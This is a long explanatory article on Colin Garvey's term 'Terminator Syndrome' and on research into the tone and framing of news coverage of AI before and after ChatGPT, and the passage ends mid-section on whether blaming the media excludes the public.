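# Colin Garvey on "Terminator Syndrome", news coverage of AI and public engagement

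## What does Garvey mean by "Terminator Syndrome"?

Colin Garvey, a social scientist of technology, introduced the term "Terminator Syndrome" in 2019 to describe a climate of opinion among artificial intelligence (AI) experts. These experts believe that the news media cover AI negatively, with imagery from the *Terminator* films, and that this coverage is to blame for public concern about the technology. Garvey thinks this belief is itself harmful because it can prevent public discussion of AI.

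The films began in 1984 with *The Terminator*, in which an AI system tries to exterminate humanity and sends a humanlike killing machine back in time to help. Editors still use pictures of the films' robots to illustrate articles about AI, so the experts' complaint has some basis. But the pictures alone don't show that the press is hostile to AI. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Chandler Maskal (2020) measured the tone of AI news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that it is negative.

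### Garvey and the two papers

Garvey, who now publishes as Shunryu Colin Garvey, received a doctorate in science and technology studies from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2019. The field examines how society and politics shape technology, and how technology shapes them. Garvey then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, split between its institute for "human-centered" AI and its center for international security.

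Garvey's dissertation, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019), examines what the risks of AI are, who creates them and who has to bear them. He drew on interviews with experts, the literature and his own observations at AI conferences. He writes that AI scientists, developers and entrepreneurs have long dismissed public concerns as the "irrational fears of an ignorant public duped by an unscrupulous media". This attitude is roughly what "Terminator Syndrome" means in the two papers.

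Both papers appeared in *OMICS: A Journal of Integrative Biology*. The shorter one, from 2019, is two pages long. Its title begins with the word "Hypothesis", followed by the question of whether "Terminator Syndrome" is a barrier to democratizing AI and to public engagement in digital health. Garvey's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists the paper among his editorials, and it is best read as a proposal. The study with Maskal is a fourteen-page peer-reviewed research article, published online in 2019 and in print in May 2020.

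Research on newspapers is unusual for a biology journal, but this study is relevant to digital health, the use of software and data in medicine. Garvey and Maskal point out that health care systems are widely adopting automated systems while the technology is still flexible, and that media portrayals and public engagement can shape a technology at that stage. Garvey already had ties to the journal, which published an interview with him about AI and medicine in 2018. He began reviewing manuscripts for it in 2019, and in 2020 he wrote about the governance of health technology with its editor-in-chief, Vural Özdemir.

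### Whose syndrome it is

Garvey and Maskal use "Terminator Syndrome" to name the "climate of risk perception" that goes with the belief that negative news coverage is to blame for public concern about AI. The name can be misread as a diagnosis of the public, as if people feared robots because they had seen too many films. "Risk perception" can also mislead, since writers on risk often use it for the way laypeople see a hazard. Here it refers to the perception of experts, who may be wrong about the press.

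The name is also a pun. Garvey and Maskal say they chose it less for the film than because "such unchecked beliefs can terminate broad public engagement on AI" before it begins. In this literature, public engagement is a two-way exchange in which people outside a technical field discuss its direction and have some influence over it, so a press release or a lecture to correct popular errors would not count.

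It helps to set the term beside a similar one. Michael Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, writes of a "Frankenstein Syndrome", by which he means a "fearful fascination" with superintelligent machines. Falk traces it to an old cultural myth and objects that it distracts people from the unintelligent automated systems already at work around them. So Falk's syndrome is the fascination itself, and anyone can have it. Garvey's is a belief about where other people's fear comes from. (Garvey edited the journal issue that carried Falk's article, so the two ideas are neighbors.)

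The 2019 hypothesis article seems to use the term in the same way. In its title, Garvey asks whether the syndrome is a barrier to public engagement, and he and Maskal also describe the experts' belief as a potential barrier to engagement. The title alone could also describe a public too frightened to take part, but the definition in the longer study strongly suggests that the term refers to the experts.

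The term "barrier" also appears in Garvey's earlier paper *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed a way to identify what stands between AI and democratic governance. "Democratizing" in the 2019 title therefore has a political sense, close to popular control over decisions about AI, whereas technology companies tend to use the word for wider access to their products.

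### Three claims inside one idea

It is easy to accept or reject Terminator Syndrome whole. That would be a mistake, because the idea bundles together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. **The negativity claim:** news coverage of AI is negative.
2. **The blame claim:** this coverage causes public concern about AI.
3. **The withdrawal claim:** experts who believe both of these things pull back from journalists and the public.

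The experts believe the negativity claim and the blame claim, but Garvey doubts both. The withdrawal claim is Garvey's own and is about how these beliefs affect the experts who hold them.

Garvey's doubt about negativity is narrower than it may look, because he also criticizes the coverage. In *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance*, Garvey (2017) complains of "frenzied media coverage" of a quarrel in which Elon Musk called AI more dangerous than North Korea's nuclear weapons and Mark Zuckerberg defended it as essentially free of risk. He thought the result was more argument than insight, and that most people were left wondering whether AI was dangerous.

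Garvey, like the experts he criticizes, dislikes the image of the killer robot. In a Stanford HAI interview, *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), he describes breaking AI risk into domains (political, military, economic and so on) partly to get away from the "very powerful image of a Terminator robot killing everyone". He disagrees with the experts that the press leans against AI and that public worry can be attributed to the press.

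His second argument about blame does not depend on newspapers. In the dissertation, he holds that growing evidence supports the public's concerns, and that AI as now practiced poses significant risks to most people. If so, the concerns are reasonable and experts are wrong to dismiss them, but people could still have got them from bad articles.

A study of tone also cannot settle the blame claim by itself. If AI news is not negative overall, then overall negativity cannot be what worries people, but a few frightening stories could, and so could films alone. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they get information about AI from movies, television and social media. In another survey, from 2016, only 19% had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator*. The 2020 study also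 cites work by Cave and colleagues, who presented eight common stories about AI to people in the UK and found that most of the stories aroused more concern than excitement. These findings don't prove that fiction causes the concern, but an expert who is wrong about the news could still be partly right about the influence of *The Terminator*.

The withdrawal claim gives the syndrome its name, and Garvey states it cautiously. He calls the belief a "potential" barrier and says it "can" terminate engagement, and the 2019 title ends in a question mark. The reasoning seems to be that an expert who thinks newspapers manufactured the public's worry has no reason to treat that worry as information about the technology. Such an expert would blame journalists, assume they had duped worried citizens, and think neither group worth consulting.

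That is plausible, but an expert with the same belief might instead give more interviews to set the record straight. Sensational stories may also help public engagement. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensationalist and potentially misleading, but argues that public engagement with such a technical subject depends on "evocative stories" that let people enter the debate.

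### Who blames whom

The evidence that experts think this way is largely anecdotal but not hard to find. The closest match to Garvey's description comes from Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nieman Lab, 2024). Nielsen reports that many computer scientists and technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He also cites Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who publicly called media coverage of AI "sensationalized crap".

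The two complaints are less alike than they sound. The private complaint repeats the negativity claim almost word for word. Lipton's complaint is about accuracy, and sensational coverage can be positive, as when an article promises miracles. Nielsen also does not record these people blaming the coverage for the public's fears or refusing to speak to reporters because of it.

Other well-known cases fit the pattern less closely. In 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then about to become president of the British Science Association, warned that a fear-driven public backlash, like the one against genetically modified crops, could stifle AI in the UK. His worry about public fear resembles the syndrome, but he did not attribute that fear to negative news. He also wanted more transparency and public engagement, partly because he feared that AI could otherwise end up "uncontrolled and unregulated"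 in the hands of a few powerful companies. Apart from that worry about public fear, only his call for education to dispel myths fits the pattern, since it assumes that much of the public's concern comes from misinformation.

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk among other dangers. She told the journalist Nick Hilden that when the group first began to talk about the risks of AI, every article on its work "had a Terminator in it". In *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Hilden reports her objection that the films make people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when real AI systems have no malevolence in them. Javorsky thinks the imagery gives people the wrong idea of the danger, whereas the experts Garvey has in mind think it makes people worry about a danger that is small or doesn't exist.

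Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* describes a 2026 case in which somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. His complaint resembles the one Garvey describes, since both blame alarming talk for a hostile reaction. But Lehane was blaming campaigners rather than journalists, and for a single violent act, so we can learn little from it about what AI experts think of news coverage.

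Some people do publicly make the negativity and blame claims together. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, including a headline about robots that "Rise Up Like the Terminator". It argues that the public's understanding of AI depends heavily on how journalists frame it. J. Samuel and colleagues, whose work appears in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia*, put "News-Driven Spread of AI Fear Sentiment" in the title of a 2025 research article.

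These later cases are awkward for the definition. Garvey and Maskal object to *unchecked* beliefs, but researchers who analyze a body of news and conclude that it is frightening have checked theirs, whether or not the analysis is good. Coverage can also change, so a belief that was wrong about the news up to 2018 could be right about the news in 2023, and it would then be strange to keep calling it a syndrome.

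### Sentiment and framing

Checking takes a method, and researchers on AI news mostly use one of two.

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of how positive or negative a text's language is. The simplest programs count words from lists of pleasant and unpleasant terms, so they can misjudge a text by missing its context. For example, a happy report that software has caught a deadly cancer early contains many negative words. Other tools are designed to assess the passage as a whole. The one Garvey and Maskal used, from Google, gives each text a sentiment score between -1 (negative) and +1 (positive). The main attraction of such scores is that they are easy to produce for thousands of articles. But they describe the tone of the language, which can differ from the writer's position on AI. An article lamenting that a promising AI laboratory has lost its funding would score as negative, even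 if its author strongly supported AI.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress in a story, which influences how readers see the subject. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads X-rays. One reporter writes about the company's sales, another about faster diagnosis, and a third about who can see the patients' records. All three articles might be equally cheerful in tone and still give readers different ideas of what is at stake. To study framing, researchers usually have to read the articles, or at least sort them into categories defined beforehand. For *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) analyzed 208 articles from a single year of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* to see whether the coverage tended toward hype or disappointment. That is a small sample compared with those used in sentiment analysis, where a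 computer rates the tone. Garvey and Maskal had six decades of news to cover, so they used a computer for the rating and added some qualitative analysis.

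## How did Garvey and Maskal measure news coverage of AI, and what did they find?

Garvey and Maskal tested only the first of the three claims in Terminator Syndrome, that news coverage of AI is negative. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's sentiment analysis tool, added a qualitative analysis, and concluded that "the available evidence does not support this claim".

### The news they analyzed

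The starting year, 1956, is usually given as the birth date of the field because researchers held the first AI workshop at Dartmouth that year. But when Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the abstracts of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, they found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977. They also found 247 that mentioned robots, a word that in the 1950s often meant guided missiles. So a study of AI news that starts in 1956 probably has almost nothing to rate from its first two decades, unless it counts robots too.

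Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, list seven sources for the study: *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC, *The International Herald Tribune*, the *International New York Times* and the Internet Video Archive. Three of the seven names come from one newspaper company, because the *Times* owned *The International Herald Tribune* and renamed it the *International New York Times* in 2013. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* describes the material as coming from *The New York Times* "and associated content", which fits the list.

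None of the seven is a tabloid, so we can't learn much from the study about the papers that experts may have had in mind when they complained about the *Terminator* and killer robots. The tool also scores only words, so a picture of a red-eyed robot above a sober article about factory automation wouldn't affect the article's score. Only the qualitative part of the study could have dealt with pictures.

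### How the tool scores a text

According to Google Cloud's user guide, *Natural Language API Basics*, the tool returns two numbers for each text, the sentiment score and a magnitude. The magnitude is the amount of emotion in the text, whether positive or negative. It starts at zero and has no upper limit, and every emotional expression adds to it, so long articles tend to have higher magnitudes than short ones.

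The guide uses the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's short speech at a Civil War cemetery, as an example. The speech scores 0.2 with a magnitude of 3.6, so the tool rates it as slightly positive but quite emotional for its length. The opening sentence, about liberty and equality, scores 0.8 by itself. The later sentences about war and the dead presumably lower the overall score.

We need both the score and the magnitude because positive and negative emotions cancel out in the score. An article might spend five paragraphs praising software that finds tumors and another five warning that the same kind of software will run lethal weapons. Its score could be near zero, about the same as that of a dry notice of a software update, but its magnitude would be high and the notice's would be low. In the guide's sample values, a score of 0.1 with a magnitude of 0.0 is neutral, while a score of 0.0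 with a magnitude of 4.0 is mixed.

The score also doesn't separate fear, which is what the experts complain about, from other negative emotions such as anger or sadness. It doesn't identify what a text is negative about either, so an article about layoffs at a struggling AI company could get the same score as one about the end of humanity.

The score also covers the whole text, not just the parts about AI. Google has a separate function, entity sentiment analysis, that tries to rate the feeling expressed about each person or thing a text mentions. That would be closer to measuring bias against AI, but the tool Garvey and Maskal name is the general one.

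### What "no support" means

Garvey and Maskal reported no support for the claim. They then turned to policy, and discussed how people perceive the risks of AI and what the critical social sciences can offer to responsible innovation in health and other fields.

Some later authors describe the result differently, and Garvey and Maskal's own wording is the safest guide. Xian and colleagues say the study found that most AI news was positive, which is a stronger claim than the abstract makes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, calls the study a "global" sentiment analysis and says it found that references to inequality, surveillance and bias had become more prominent. "Global" overstates the scope of a list built around *The New York Times*. A sentiment score measures tone, so it can't detect growing interest in a topic such as surveillance.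 The qualitative part might have found something like this, but the abstract doesn't report it.

An invented example shows why the difference in wording matters. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year. Ninety are mildly cheerful pieces about products and investment, each with a sentiment score of +0.2. The other ten are about machines wiping out humanity, and each scores -0.8. The average is:

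(90 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8) / 100 = (18 − 8) / 100 = +0.10

The coverage is slightly positive on average, even though one article in ten is terrifying. An expert who complained about "the media" after reading the terrifying articles would be wrong about the average, but those articles would be real, and they might be the ones readers remember.

Whether most of the coverage in the same invented example counts as positive depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff between positive and neutral. Google Cloud tells users to choose their own cutoff, and suggests that someone might begin by counting scores above 0.25 as clearly positive and later lower the cutoff to 0.15. In the example, that change would raise the number of positive articles from none to ninety out of 100.

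Finding no support for a negative bias also doesn't prove that there is no bias. Coverage is biased against AI if journalists treat it worse than it deserves, or worse than they treat other subjects (which would take comparison coverage to establish). If a technology were doing a great deal of good and reporters made it sound ordinary, the scores would be neutral but the coverage would be unfair. Bad news about a harmful product, on the other hand, may be fair.

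The weaker result is nearly enough for Garvey's purposes, because anyone who makes a claim about the press is responsible for supporting it. But the study doesn't prove that the press treats AI fairly.

### Studies in which people did the rating

Two other studies from the same years relied on human readers. Both describe the press before ChatGPT, not current coverage, but they cover much of the same period as Garvey and Maskal's study and are the best check on it.

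Fast and Horvitz started with every article *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million in all. They picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, they paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI and to mark any specific hopes or concerns. After the researchers removed irrelevant paragraphs and grouped the rest by article, optimistic articles were roughly two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the 30 years.

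One of the concerns on their list was loss of control, with Skynet, the AI system in the *Terminator* films, as their example. Counting articles that raised this concern is therefore nearly a direct count of the coverage that experts complain about. Their share of AI articles more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Negative views of AI's effect on jobs also increased sharply, but so did hopes for AI in health care.

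The loss-of-control trend is based on only 231 mentions in 30 years. The data are also somewhat noisy, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Still, a threefold increase is hard to explain by noise alone, and they found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The *Times* was mostly optimistic about AI while also publishing more about losing control of it. As in the invented example, both can be true at once, and an average would show only the optimism.

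(Horvitz is an AI researcher at Microsoft. So at least one prominent AI expert had gone and checked the tone of the coverage two years before Garvey named the syndrome.)

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, worked on a smaller scale but had their coders read whole articles. They found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, and drew a random sample of 399, balanced by newspaper and year. Three trained graduate students recorded the topics, risks and benefits in each article, and whether it was positive, negative or mixed.

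Coverage was much more evenly balanced than in the *Times* study, with 52.9% of the articles discussing at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% at least one risk. About a quarter discussed both, and sentiment scores handle these articles worst. The articles also discussed risks such as job losses, privacy and misuse in more specific terms than the benefits, so readers may have come away with a clearer idea of the risks.

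These results show little sign of the *Terminator*. Science fiction was the main topic of only 15 of the 399 articles and threats from AI were the main topic of another 34, compared with 143 for business and the economy. Journalists who mentioned threats to human existence tended to be vague about them. But Chuan and colleagues found more negative articles as coverage grew, especially in 2018, and the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018.

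### How well the result stands up

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier research and cited Garvey and Maskal's study as an example of sentiment analysis that relies on a "black box", meaning that it is hard to interpret the scores or examine the results in detail. Google's tool gives a score without explaining it, whereas a simple word-counting program lets a skeptic look up which words made an article negative.

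In its *GEG* comparison, the GDELT Project, a group that monitors news worldwide, checked Google's scores against those of seven word-counting tools on 69 million English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Google's tool and the group's own tone measure agreed about 90% of the time on whether an article was positive or negative, excluding articles that Google's tool scored at exactly zero. Agreement on *how* positive or negative an article was was much weaker, with correlations for individual articles between 0.27 and 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

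So the Google tool's results are not unusual, at least on whether a story is positive or negative, though two programs can agree and both be wrong. The disagreements tended to come in complicated stories, such as one about a rise in fatal car crashes that also discussed a new life-saving technology, and a lot of AI news is complicated in this way.

Google can also change the tool, so someone who repeated the study today might not get the same numbers. The GDELT Project notes that Google had dropped one of the original outputs, polarity, and that the score only appeared in late 2016.

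The human readers' results are a better answer to the black-box objection. The readers didn't rely on Google's model, and they didn't find a mostly hostile press either. This makes the objection much weaker against the overall result, though it still applies to finer claims, such as the exact score for a given year.

The three studies' findings are less independent than their agreement suggests. All three rely on *The New York Times*, so they mainly confirm something about that paper's coverage. Fast and Horvitz used nothing else, and the *Times* supplied 1,475 of the 2,485 articles that Chuan and colleagues found. The *New York Post*, the one tabloid on their list, supplied 14. Ryazanov and colleagues make the same criticism of the field in general, and point out that most people get their news from free websites rather than from a paper like the *Times*.

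Ryazanov and colleagues also point out that tone differs from framing, and Fast and Horvitz had already written that "traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism versus pessimism". The studies that used human raters help only in part. They measured something closer to what the experts complain about and still didn't find mainly negative coverage, but they also found growing worry about control, jobs and ethics, which a sentiment score could easily have missed.

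They don't help with the problem of pooling six decades. Ryazanov and colleagues argue that in studies covering several decades, outdated material skews conclusions about the state of the news. They cite Brantner and Saurwein, who found that about 40% of all mentions of AI in Austrian media between 1991 and 2018 fell in the final year.

Older articles have little effect on the overall result if every article counts equally, because the last few years dominate, but if every year counts equally, a handful of articles from 1983 weigh as much as the many from 2018. Either way, a single average for 1956 to 2018 can't show whether the tone of coverage was changing at the end of that period, and Chuan and colleagues saw negative articles increase in 2018. Experts who complained about the press that year were presumably thinking of recent articles.

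## Has news coverage of AI become negative since ChatGPT?

News coverage of AI has probably become somewhat more negative since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But in most studies of the newer coverage, positive articles still outnumber negative ones. Researchers who compared AI news with other news from the same outlets found no sign of bias against AI.

Garvey and Maskal's study predates ChatGPT. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, it used a dataset of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 2018 and a broader dataset from three months of 2017 and 2018, and found no negative bias in either.

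### AI news compared with other news

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, but many mentioned AI only in passing or had nothing to do with it, such as stories about Air India. So they had a language model list each article's three central topics, and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among them. For comparison, they added 1,000 randomly chosen rejected articles from each of the four regions, for a total of 12,924.

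Piper and Pearman ran every article through two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model for the moral of the story in one sentence, a few keywords for that moral, and a rating of positive, neutral or negative. For example, the moral of a story about a lawyer whose chatbot invented court cases might be that people should check a machine's answers, with "caution" and "responsibility" as keywords. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, they wrote eight versions of the instructions and chose one at random for each article.

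AI articles were less often negative than the comparison coverage in all four regions. In North America, the predicted share of negative articles was 33.1% for AI and 40.8% for the comparison coverage. In the other three regions, it ranged from 12.8% to 14.7% for AI and from 14.9% to 24.5% for the comparison coverage.

The North American newspapers behind the 33.1% figure were even more negative about other subjects. Without that comparison, the figure would seem to support the experts who complain about the press, since it is more than twice the share elsewhere. News is often about things that go wrong, so a newspaper can be negative about AI simply because it is negative about most things. An average score for AI articles can't separate that habit from a bias against AI, so the comparison with other coverage matters.

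An average can also mislead in the other direction. A newspaper's AI coverage might look friendly because 60% of its articles about AI are positive, even though 80% of its articles about other new technologies are.

Piper and Pearman's statistical estimates imply that North American newspapers published more negative articles about AI than positive ones. Only about 25% of the articles were positive, compared with more than half in each of the other regions. The estimates also imply that AI articles were less often negative than articles on other subjects mainly because more of them were neutral. Among the articles that weren't neutral, about 43% of those on AI were positive, compared with about 41% of those on other subjects.

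The morals also differed by region. North American articles stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They take this as a sign that the caution comes largely from a general negativity in North American news. I put less weight on this adjustment than on the comparison coverage, because it uses the sentiment of the AI articles themselves. If worry about AI made those articles negative, the adjustment would hide some of that worry.

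The comparison coverage also has problems. It all came from the same search for "AI", so it isn't a random sample of the news, and it covers many subjects, though the fairest comparison might be with other new technologies. More seriously, under the printed instructions, the models had to rate how each story represents *AI*, which makes little sense for an article about something else. The models may have rated the whole story in those cases, so the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Piper and Pearman had people check the keywords, but they don't report a similar check of the sentiment ratings. Their study is still the most direct test of bias among these, but it needs repeating with a better sentiment question.

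### Before and after the launch

Piper and Pearman don't report how the tone changed over time. Ryazanov and colleagues looked at change over only one year, from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including tabloids such as the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun* and the *New York Post*.

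According to the paper's summary, media attention rose tenfold, but the paper's monthly counts rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many.

To study the content, Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels each sentence with the kinds of situation it describes, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of all labels that were warnings roughly tripled. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger or posed no clear threat.

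This is good evidence that frightening articles became more common. Coverage of AI grew and a larger share of articles used danger-related language, so these sites went from publishing about 50 such articles a month to nearly 380. An expert who felt in early 2023 that alarming stories about AI were suddenly everywhere was noticing a real increase.

Much of the newly reported danger was fairly ordinary, however. The increase came largely from specific misuses such as fraud, and the new worries included cheating on school exams. About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as a person, both before and after ChatGPT's launch. But vague threats from AI roughly doubled as a share of danger-related sentences, and some of those may have been closer to the *Terminator*.

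In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) looked at a longer period and found a much smaller change. Paluch ran 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets through a program that counts positive and negative words. The tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how much articles typically differ from one another). Over seven years that is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice. The decline was similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

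Meanwhile, language about the future became more hopeful. Paluch measured this separately, using lists of words that express positive or negative expectations. The two trends are compatible, because a journalist can write gravely about AI's present effects and still expect great things from it.

Paluch found no overall break in either trend when he compared the 30 days before ChatGPT's launch with the 30 days after. That doesn't contradict Ryazanov and colleagues, because a month may be too short to show the change they found over half a year. Paluch also searched only for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so he would have missed articles that just said "ChatGPT".

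The technology press seems to have become more emotional about AI, both positively and negatively. Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, rated 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 on ten sites, including *Wired* and TechCrunch. Coverage was more positive than negative overall, but both shares grew after 2022. The results also varied widely from month to month. In April 2024 the average article was 67% positive, but by July more than half of the average article was negative, so the conclusion of a study covering only one of those months could depend on which month it chose.

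(Jain and Ranganathan write that Garvey and Maskal coined "Terminator Syndrome" to show how negative coverage affects public concern. That is close to the belief the term was meant to criticize.)

### Studies of headlines

The strongest academic support for the experts' complaint is *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (2025), in which Samuel, Khanna and colleagues analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI. They concluded that persistent fear-laden language in the coverage fuels an "AI phobia", but their numbers are milder than that conclusion suggests.

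The preprint *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) covers 67,091 Google News headlines from November 2020 to February 2024. People read a random 12,000 of them and marked 1,284 (10.7%) as likely to cause fear, worry, anxiety or concern. Results from four automatic tools were positive on the whole. One, which had to label every headline positive or negative, rated about 60% of the full set positive. Of the other three, two gave a mildly positive average and one a slightly negative average.

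Samuel and colleagues respond to this in the preprint by comparing frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, where the small amount is what matters. The point is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that news coverage is negative with the claim that some of it is harmful. To test that, we would have to study readers rather than count headlines.

The fear category was also broad. It included a headline about OpenAI trying to create AI as smart as humans with money from Microsoft, on the grounds that it raises social and ethical concerns. The preprint lists "AI ethics" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear. It leaves separating justified warnings from hype to future research, so we can't tell how much of the 10.7% is unreasonable.

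Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, measured "AI anxiety" in headlines because they thought positive and negative were the wrong categories. They give the example of an *El País* headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which even a person would struggle to classify. Their index uses nine features of a headline, including whether AI performs the action, whether the headline is about the future, and whether it mentions a threat such as AI escaping human control. They applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, again from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch.

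The index rose by 10.59% overall. It rose by 61.41% in the five regional newspapers but fell by 6.82% in the five national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that the regional papers had less expertise to draw on when they suddenly had to cover AI. They also ran an ordinary sentiment analysis, which found that negative headlines became more common after ChatGPT's launch but were still clearly outnumbered by positive ones.

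I'm not sure how much the regional jump means. The rise for the group is larger than at any of the four regional papers whose figures they discuss, which can happen when the mix of papers changes. Before the launch, many of the regional headlines came from *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten papers. Afterward, more came from papers such as the *Manchester Evening News*, which had the highest anxiety score. The nine features also don't correlate very strongly with one another, and some of them, such as question marks and addressing the reader as "you", are signs of clickbait more than of fear.

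Later headlines look calmer. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint about 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, rated 18.3% of them positive, 5.1% negative and the rest neutral. The headlines with a strong slant also leaned toward opportunities rather than risks.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because Ryazanov and colleagues counted references to danger, while Paluch measured tone. Even a cheerful report on a bank's new defense against AI-generated scam calls would add to the first count. References to danger can therefore increase while tone stays nearly flat, as it did in Paluch's data.

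Headlines and full articles also give different results. A headline has only about ten words, often none of them emotional, which helps explain why so many came out as neutral in 2024 and 2025. But editors write headlines to attract attention, so a headline can be more alarming than its article. Studies of headlines therefore measure what people see as they scroll more than what journalists wrote.

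The choice of sources probably matters even more. Xian and colleagues rated 24,827 articles about generative AI and found that 66% were neutral and 28% positive, which leaves about 6% negative. But more than 3,000 of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements, and companies rarely announce bad news about their products. In the same data, American national newspapers were less positive than local and specialized American outlets, a group that included both services. PR Newswire was also one of the largest sources of headlines for Samuel and colleagues, so their sample may understate how frightening ordinary journalism is.

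An article's tone also depends on who gets to speak in it. Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone in three leading American newspapers, but a more positive one in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. That study also found the reporting more critical than people had assumed. All these newspapers are prominent and have the staff to question a company's account.

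Piper and Pearman cite a 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, which also found AI news to be more negative in North America than in other regions. American experts who read American newspapers may therefore think the media are more negative about AI than they would if they read the world's press. However, one of the two Chinese sources in Piper and Pearman's data is *China Daily*, which is state-owned, so a more positive tone there may reflect government policy more than journalists' opinions of AI.

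Only Piper and Pearman used comparison coverage, which limits what the other studies can show about both bias and change. If AI news became more negative after 2022, other news may have too, in which case the change would have nothing to do with AI. The small decline in tone that Paluch found could easily be part of such a general trend. The increase in danger-related language is harder to explain this way, because Ryazanov and colleagues looked only at sentences that mention AI, and the two readers increasingly found AI itself to be the danger.

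Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma, a media-monitoring company, analyzed 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets in 2025 and classed 57% as positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. None of these studies includes news from after 2025, so they can't be used to judge whether an expert who complains about 2026 coverage is right.

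## Does blaming the media keep the public out of decisions about AI?

There is little evidence that experts who blame the media for public concern withdraw from public debate. Many seem to keep talking to the public, but mostly to correct it, which gives people no more say in decisions than if the experts said nothing. Experiments show that the way a news story presents AI can change people's opinions, but not that news coverage is the main source of their concern.

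### Does news coverage cause the concern?

People's opinions of AI often vary with the news they follow, but a survey can't easily show which came first. Alarming articles may worry people, or people who are already worried may click on more of them. Something else, such as losing a job to software, could also lead to both.

Most research on the subject has this problem. For *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Filip Biały, Mark Elliot and Robert Meckin reviewed 251 studies, mostly on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers show different versions of a text to different people and compare their answers.

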